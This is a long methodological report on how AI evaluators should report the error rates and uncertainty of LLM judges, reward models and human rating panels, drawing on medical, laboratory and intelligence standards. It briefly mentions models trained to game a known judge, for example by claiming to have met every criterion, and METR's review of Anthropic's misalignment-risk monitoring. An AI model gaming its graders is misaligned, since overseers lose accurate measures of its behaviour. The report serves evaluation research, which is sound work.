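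The second guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its *Best Practice* of July 2026 advises third-party evaluators on automated tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, proposes minimum requirements. No law requires anyone to follow either document.

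The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that breach those duties. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". In other words, results should reflect the model rather than flaws in the test, hold outside the test, and be reproducible by others. A judge that makes more errors on one model than on another threatens internal validity, but these requirements are too general to determine how much evidence about a judge is enough.

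Government purchasing could make some of the voluntary advice harder to ignore. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, plan to write "guidelines and checklists" for evaluating AI. The administration has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to test the AI systems it buys. If a checklist included a grader's error rates, vendors might have to supply them even though no law requires it.

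### What the guides ask about graders

The table compares the Network's and ISED's requests, with examples of related rules in the NIST draft and the EU Code.

| Item | Network | ISED | Related rules elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge version and prompt | Record versions, prompts and settings, and keep the judge's logs | Report both | NIST: document the settings. EU: reproducibility |
| Human check | Validate the judge on a representative sample | State how far people audited the scores | EU: internal validity |
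| Error rates | Check the grader's "bias and calibration" | No specific request | EU: internal validity |
| Intervals | Report standard errors or intervals | Report confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | NIST: the same |
| Scope | State what the evaluation covers and excludes | State the intended use and where results may not generalize | NIST: qualified claims. EU: external validity |
| Conflicts of interest | No request | Disclose ties to the developer or deployer | EU: outside evaluators, with exceptions |
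| Withheld material | Private test items can reduce contamination | Withhold dangerous data, attack methods and some test items | NIST: consider sharing item-level results |

The main gap in these standards is the reporting of error rates. The Network tells evaluators to ensure that a judge's outputs are "validated against human judgements on a representative sample", but does not ask them to publish the result. ISED asks to what degree humans audited automated scores, but an evaluator could answer that people checked 200 verdicts and leave out that 30 of them were wrong.

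Academic advice can be stricter. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how to get web content into AI-written answers, recommends reporting agreement, sensitivity, specificity and patterns of disagreement as well as correlation. It also cites a study whose automated verifier was 95.6% accurate on a manually checked sample. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the errors were mostly false alarms or misses.

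The Network's document does not cover the interpretation of results, so it offers little help in getting from a judge's scores to a claim about a model. It also excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Evaluators often use LLM judges for these tests, as *SciIntBench* does.

A single grader can treat two models very differently, as Mistral Large did in Fiedler's biology test. The Network is therefore too optimistic when it recommends using the same grader for every model so that evaluators compare the outputs themselves and not "differences in how they are judged".

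The Network gives sounder advice when it tells evaluators to tune prompts and other settings on separate data. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. That share may be too small for a judge's labeled items. Out of 385 items, it leaves 77 to 116, which gives a margin of error of 5.5 to 6.7 points around 90% agreement. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more.

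ISED's advice on intervals is also incomplete. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling the questions. If an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 had produced the 83, the corrected score would be 88%, with an interval of about 76% to 100%, even with those error rates known exactly. ISED asks for an interval and the extent of the human audit, but not for an interval that accounts for the audit's findings.

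### What medicine requires of a diagnostic test

A diagnostic test resembles an LLM judge in that researchers check its verdicts against a reference that they treat as correct. STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a checklist that dates from 2003, tells medical researchers what to report about such a check. Its current version, from 2015, has 30 items. Several of them have a direct equivalent for judges:

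| STARD asks for | Equivalent for an LLM judge |
|---|---|
| A table of test results against the reference standard | The four counts of right and wrong verdicts |
| Whether the people assessing one test knew the other's result | Whether raters saw the judge's verdicts |
| The cutoff for a positive result, and whether researchers set it beforehand | The same, for the score at which the judge flags a response |
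| How researchers handled unclear or missing results | How they counted ties, refusals to grade and unreadable verdicts |
| The planned sample size and how researchers chose it | The same, for the number of human labels |
| How severe the disease was in patients who had it | How obvious the violations were |

Neither the Network nor ISED asks for any of these in its advice on judges. The last one would reveal a possible spectrum effect. The STARD checklist also includes the study's registration number, which lets readers compare the published analysis with the original plan. The Network calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but does not mention it in its instructions on judges.

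STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI. They cover the datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and possible bias against groups of patients. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society organizations ask for something similar in general AI evaluations. They urge NIST to recommend separate results for legally protected groups when AI systems are used for high-stakes purposes such as housing or hiring. The judge's error rates would need the same breakdown, because a judge that misses more discriminatory answers about one group than about another can hide the difference that the evaluation is meant to detect.

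### What laboratories require of a measurement

Laboratories that make physical measurements follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as GUM. It treats a result as incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. A laboratory first corrects for the systematic errors it knows about. It then lists the remaining sources of uncertainty and expresses each one as a standard deviation. Some of these figures come from repeated measurements and others from expert judgment or earlier experience. If the sources are independent, they combine as

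u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + ...)

Such a list for a judge's corrected score might look like this:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | 1.5 points | Sampling formula |
| Human labels used to correct the judge | 2.0 points | Sampling formula |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | 1.0 points | Scores under several wordings |
| Errors that the human raters share | 1.7 points | Expert opinion that they are at most 3 points either way |

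For the last row, GUM usually treats every value within the range as equally likely, so the standard deviation is 3/√3, or 1.7. The combined figure is 3.2 points. Laboratories usually double it, which gives a margin of 6.4 points. An ordinary confidence interval, which would cover only the uncertainty from the test questions, would have a margin of about 3 points. The last row rests on opinion, but a reader can see that and substitute another value.

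The NIST draft partly follows this tradition. The Princeton comment notes that the draft's advice on uncertainty draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, a guide to measurement uncertainty. But the draft only cautions that an analysis "may not statistically account for" factors such as prompt format. GUM would require a laboratory that knew such a factor mattered to estimate its effect.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, adds rules about scope. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory and lists the tests that the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water cannot present its results for lead in soil as accredited. If it changes a validated method, it must check whether the change affects the validation and, if so, validate the method again. The Network asks evaluators to record the judge's version but not to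 repeat the validation when the version changes. In its own housing evaluation, NFHA identified the possible retirement of the judge model as a significant risk. It wants evaluators to have a documented procedure for replacing a judge.

When a laboratory reports that a product meets a limit, ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a decision rule, which states how the laboratory accounted for uncertainty. Suppose a company allows at most 5% unsafe responses, and an evaluation finds 4%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The model passes if only the estimate has to be within the limit, but fails if the whole interval does, because the interval extends to 6%. Readers therefore need to know the rule to interpret a reported pass.

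The comparison with laboratories is limited because a laboratory can trace its scale back to an international standard for the kilogram through a chain of calibrations, while helpfulness and harmlessness have only human labels. A judge's list of uncertainties will therefore rely more on opinion than a laboratory's, and this is a reason to publish it.

### How often researchers report validation

No survey seems to have counted how many papers or system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) describe how well their judges agree with people. The closest figure is about uncertainty in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

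Other evidence is less systematic. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that researchers who replace human ratings with an LLM's typically justify this only by reporting agreement between the two. Of the six studies compared at the end of the section on validation studies, three gave an interval for their main agreement or error figure, and only one clearly fixed an acceptance rule in advance. Reporting in these six is probably better than average, since all of them had at least validated their grader.

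Even advocates of better reporting can leave out a grader's error rate. The Princeton researchers used an LLM to check AI agents' records for broken rules, and concluded that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in a customer service benchmark. Their comment doesn't give the LLM's error rate, though it may be too short to include one.

The same letter gives a good reason to report such errors. In that benchmark, grading mistakes made agents look overconfident, and nearly all the agents' confidence scores improved when the researchers used only tasks with verified grading. In a hypothetical example, an agent that is 95% confident on every task and succeeds on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated. If the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of the successes, the agent appears to succeed on 85.5% of tasks and to be overconfident by 9.5 points.

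### Cost

Human labels are expensive, so strict requirements could exclude small teams. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. A comparison of ten models would therefore need at least 300 labels, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. The paper also says it is "never" correct to report judge scores without any measure of their agreement with people, unless the judges themselves are the subject of the study.

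Thirty labels are a low minimum. If a judge matches 27 of them, the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 74% to 97%. But the labels can do more than check the judge. With the tuned prediction-powered method and an unlimited number of judged items, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²) labels

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge ratings. With a ρ² of 0.5, 30 labels are worth 60. With a ρ² of 0.2, they are worth about 38, and the paper considers any judge below that level too poor to justify its use.

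Kim proposes a similar design, in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a random subsample. The estimate stays valid in large samples even if the LLM's ratings predict the human ratings poorly, because the researchers know each item's chance of receiving a human rating. Kim's formulas give the number of human and LLM ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, so a team can work out the cost before it starts.

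ISED suggests matching the amount of disclosure to the system's potential impact and risk, so small, low-stakes projects could disclose less. The Network leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should take first. The judge's version, its prompt and the four counts are a sensible start, because reporting them takes almost no extra work once a team has checked the judge.

### Confidentiality

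A complete report could reveal dangerous test questions or ways around a model's safeguards. ISED addresses this by varying the amount of detail by audience. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get sensitive material under controls, and the developer may get a full account of the model's weaknesses.

A grader's error counts are rarely sensitive. Knowing that a judge caught 63 of 83 violations does not help anyone cause another one. The judge's prompt is more likely to be sensitive, because a rubric for grading answers about weapons may describe what a correct answer contains. For secret datasets, ISED recommends explaining how the evaluators created and validated the data, perhaps with a few harmless examples. Evaluators could do the same for a secret rubric and share the full text only with an outside auditor.

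### Box-ticking

A paper can satisfy a reporting checklist without showing how reliable its judge is. "92% agreement with humans" would meet a requirement for a human check, but a judge that never flagged anything reached that figure in the earlier example with 83 violations in 1,000 responses. A requirement to publish the four counts is harder to meet without informing readers, because they can calculate the sensitivity and specificity themselves.

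Evidence from medicine suggests that checklists improve reporting slowly. Korevaar and colleagues found that diagnostic studies published in leading journals in 2012 reported about 15 of the 25 items on the original STARD checklist, up from about 12 in 2000, before the checklist existed. Other changes in medical publishing may explain part of that improvement.

### Gaming

If evaluators publish a judge's prompt and version, developers can train models to get high scores from it. NFHA points out in its letter that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimization, and ISED warns that overly rigid reporting standards could encourage gaming.

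Keeping test data secret partly prevents models from being trained on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program from July 2026 in which NIST tests models on datasets that it keeps out of their training. ISED recommends withholding part of each benchmark. It adds that this part may have to be large, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training.

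Keeping test questions secret does not help if a model has learned what a known judge rewards, such as claims to have met every criterion. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping a second judge private, or by having people label a fresh sample of the model's answers. The evaluator can still publish the private judge's error counts, since developers can learn from them how often the judge errs but not what it rewards.

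## Wording the claim

Suppose two teams each find that their judge accepts 90 of 100 right answers. Both can report a sensitivity of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.95. The first team drew the answers at random and had experts label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The second team's developers picked the answers themselves and looked at each verdict before labeling. The intervals are identical because the formula treats both sets as random samples with correct labels, so it accounts only for sampling error. The second team's evidence is much weaker, but the interval doesn't show this, so a team has to state separately how good it thinks its evidence is.

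### Likelihood and confidence in three fields

Climate science, intelligence analysis and medicine all have rules for stating a finding's probability separately from confidence in the finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has used the same basic system since 2010. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, which is a probability, from confidence, which is a judgment about whether a finding is valid.

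IPCC authors base their confidence in a finding on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Agreement here means that different studies and experts support the same conclusion, not that two raters gave the same label. The authors then use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, and explain their reasoning in the text. No formula links the ratings to the level, and "high confidence" does not stand for a percentage. Authors usually give either a likelihood or a confidence level. A finding with a probability needs no confidence level if confidence in it is high or very high.

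US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It distinguishes likelihood, which describes an event, from confidence, which describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior readers showed that sentences combining the two had confused them. For example, "We have high confidence that a failure is unlikely" contains two judgments, and a hurried reader may take them for one very strong one.

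Both systems define their likelihood terms, but they define them differently:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
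| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

US intelligence analysts call an 85% probability "very likely", while IPCC authors call it "likely". Neither scale suits rare failures. On the IPCC scale, a model that fails once in 200 responses and one that fails once in 100,000 would both be "exceptionally unlikely" to fail. The US scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

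In medicine, many guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel reports each estimate with its confidence interval and rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Studies of how accurate a diagnostic test is, which are the closest medical equivalent of a judge's validation study, can also start at high. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five reasons, all of which can apply to an evaluator:

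| Reason to lower the rating | Example for a judge |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Raters saw the judge's verdicts, or developers tuned the prompt on the test items |
| Inconsistency | The judge's error rates differ between studies, and nobody knows why |
| Indirectness | The labels cover other models or another language |
| Imprecision | The interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable error rates |
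| Publication bias | The team tried several benchmarks and reported the most favorable one |

GRADE separates the two statements less strictly than the other systems, because a wide interval also lowers the certainty rating. But it is probably the easiest of the three to adapt to evaluators, since its reasons for lowering a rating match problems that a validation study can have. A rating of "moderate, because the labels cover only one of the two chatbots" is also more useful than "moderate" alone, since a reader who cares only about that chatbot can ignore the deduction.

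### How readers understand "likely"

Defining a term does not ensure that readers use the definition. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each person read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one about heat waves that will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording.

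The volunteers were in four groups. One got no help with the terms, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a numerical range next to the term in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one. The next table compares the median best estimates of the groups that saw numbers in the sentences with those of the groups that didn't.

| Term | IPCC definition | Without numbers | With numbers |
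|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, people read the IPCC's extreme probability terms as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Including numbers in the sentences reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

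The table of definitions helped much less. Only 6% of people who could consult it gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those with no help. A glossary at the back of a report will probably not help much either.

Readers' own ranges also depended on how precise the printed numbers were. They averaged about 11 points when the range printed next to "very likely" was five points wide, and 23 points when it was the official range.

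The study was small and took place at one university. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because the first 79 volunteers could only join one of the two groups without numbers. Some sentences also contained double negatives ("very unlikely that … will not continue"), which may have confused people, though the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

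A much larger experiment, summarized in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), gave similar results. People in 25 samples, covering 17 languages, gave almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences and were randomly assigned to see the text with or without numbers. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" in the heat wave sentence to mean around 70%, and adding numbers doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

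Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some people may have been unable to set aside their own views of the events' probability. The definitions may also be part of the problem. Budescu describes an alternative set of ranges based on how Americans ordinarily use the words. About 40% of Australian and British readers' answers fit these ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

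These findings come from members of the public reading about the climate, and engineers reading about an LLM judge may do better. Still, it is just as easy to write "the judge catches 90% of violations" as "the judge will very likely catch a violation". If a team does want to use a word, it should put the number next to it, as in "unlikely (10–20%)".

Budescu and colleagues also advise authors to define the event before they give its probability. Their volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a precise rise in sea level. The sentence "our judge is 90% reliable" doesn't define the event, so readers can accept the 90% and still disagree about what "reliable" means.

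### The 85% claim, rewritten

Writers can usually replace a vague property with the observation behind it. In a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic explains that its phrase "safer than its predecessor" means that a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

"Our judge agrees with humans 85% of the time" can be rewritten in the same way. The details and figures in the next three statements are invented.

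> In October 2026, we tested our judge (prompt version 3 on model X, release of October 2) on English replies from our two chatbots to adults' health questions. Two physicians labeled randomly drawn replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. We used the first 100 accurate and the first 100 inaccurate replies. The judge accepted 90 of the accurate ones (sensitivity 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.95) and rejected 70 of the inaccurate ones (specificity 0.70, 0.60 to 0.78). About three-quarters of the chatbots' replies are accurate. With that mix, the judge agrees with the physicians about 85% of the time, and about one in ten of the replies it accepts is inaccurate. The intervals account only for chance in which replies were drawn. We rate the evidence as moderate because, although the sample was random and the physicians worked blind, this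 is a single study with one small panel. We use the judge to estimate the share of accurate replies, after correcting for its errors, but not to approve individual replies. We have not tested it on other languages, questions from children, other chatbots, or models trained to score well with it.

The 85% is still there, but readers can now see where it comes from (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70) and work out the figure for a different mix.

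The counts in the statement need no hedging such as "appears to have accepted", because the judge did accept 90 of those 100 replies. The interval belongs where the team generalizes to other replies, since that is where the uncertainty arises. The statement also frames the errors both ways, because framing affects how people react to a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of dying, which sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Similarly, "agrees 85% of the time" sounds reassuring, whereas "one in ten of the replies it accepts is inaccurate" makes a reader think about what happens to those replies.

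An abstract or a slide may have room for only one sentence:

> In an October 2026 test on our chatbots' health replies, the judge accepted 90 of 100 accurate replies but also 30 of 100 inaccurate ones.

This leaves out the intervals, which a reader can reconstruct from the counts, but it includes the judge's main weakness. If the sentence ended at "accurate replies", it would still be true but would mislead readers.

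### Statements for a reward model and a human panel

A statement about a reward model also has to specify the policy and the amount of optimization:

> In October 2026, we tested reward model R, version 2, for choosing the best of 16 answers from policy P to English health questions. On 500 pairs of P's answers, each to a different question, it ranked 390 the way our raters did (78%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 81%). On 200 further questions, raters compared the answer it chose from 16 with a random answer from P, without knowing which was which. They preferred the chosen answer on 130 (65%, 58% to 71%). The intervals account only for chance in which questions were chosen. We rate the evidence as moderate for this use, because the raters were not physicians and may have missed medical errors. We have not tested R with more than 16 answers, with other policies or as a reward in reinforcement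 learning. We have not checked whether its score differences predict how often raters prefer an answer, and its scores are not comparable between questions.

The short version should use the result that is closest to the intended use, even though the 78% looks better:

> On 130 of 200 health questions, raters preferred the answer that reward model R chose from 16 candidates over a random answer. We have not tested R for reinforcement learning.

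A statement about a human panel should not present agreement as accuracy:

> In October 2026, three nurses each labeled the same 300 English health replies from our chatbots as accurate or inaccurate. They had printed instructions and an hour of training, did not know which chatbot had written a reply, and did not discuss the replies. All three gave the same label to 228 replies (76%). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68) for the individual nurses' labels, not their majority vote. This is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, so we use the majority label only to compare average scores, and we publish all the individual labels. These figures measure how far the nurses agree, not how often they are right. We have not compared their labels with those of specialists, and we do not know whether other nurses would agree as often.

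In one sentence:

> Three nurses working separately all agreed on 228 of 300 replies (alpha 0.60), but we have not measured how often they were right.

### METR's review of a risk report

Writers can make the same separation when the claim is a broad judgment not based on an error rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from its own models, uses words such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" in the headings that state its main claims. Neither the IPCC's scale nor the US one includes "somewhat unlikely", so readers familiar with those scales could not assign it a range. One of the report's overall conclusions is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, is low.

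METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately state a best guess, the grounds for it and its limits.

Their best guess is that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They base this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than on safeguards or alignment training preventing it. Readers can tell from this that the conclusion will need a new review when a much more capable model appears, even if the safeguards stay the same.

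The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, but they call its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second point corresponds to a judge's sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 1% if the methods detect a high risk 95% of the time, but only to about 15% if they detect it 30% of the time. A reader who knew only that the reviewers agreed with Anthropic could easily assume the first case.

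Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report.

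The wording's one clear weakness is that "low" has no number. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance could both count as low, yet they might call for very different decisions. The reviewers may have had good reasons not to give a figure, but even a rough range, labeled as opinion, would have shown readers whether the reviewers and METR meant the same thing.

Two further METR documents, both from November, address other wording problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A single overall verdict would have hidden one of these findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR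 had found most informative. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This tells readers how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, although they still cannot check it.

Statements like these also need a record of their revisions. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report and published both versions, each with an appendix on the differences.

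### When to decline to give a number

For some claims, any number would be made up. The IPCC guidance ties the form of a statement to what its authors know, and the same steps work for evaluators:

| What the authors know | What IPCC authors report | Example for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | The state of the evidence, with no confidence level | Raters cannot agree on what counts as a violation |
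| Its direction but not its size | A confidence level, if possible | Users reported 12 errors, and all of them were missed violations |
| Its order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible, and the assumptions | False alarms are nearer to 1% than to 10% |
| A range | A probability for the range, if possible | Sensitivity is between 0.83 and 0.95 |
| A probability or a full distribution | That probability or distribution | A reward model's score differences match preference rates on new data |

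Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Readers need to know whether a judge's accuracy was measured at 50% or has never been measured.

A small sample is rarely a reason to withhold a figure. If a judge is right on 9 of 10 randomly chosen items, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%, and reporting it shows readers how uncertain the estimate is. Labels that have no bearing on the quantity are a much worse problem. A team that labeled only the responses its judge flagged can report what share of the flags were correct, but not the judge's sensitivity, because it never looked for missed violations. Likewise, a team with only English labels cannot report the judge's reliability in Japanese.

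If a team declines to judge how reliable a grader is, people who have to make a decision will guess, often with less information than the team has. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A team can offer an opinion and label it as one: "We have no Japanese labels. Two of us who read Japanese expect the judge to miss more errors there than in English, because it misread several idioms in the 15 replies we looked at." This gives the expected direction and the basis for it without inventing a rate. To replace the opinion with a measurement, the team would need to label a random sample of Japanese replies.
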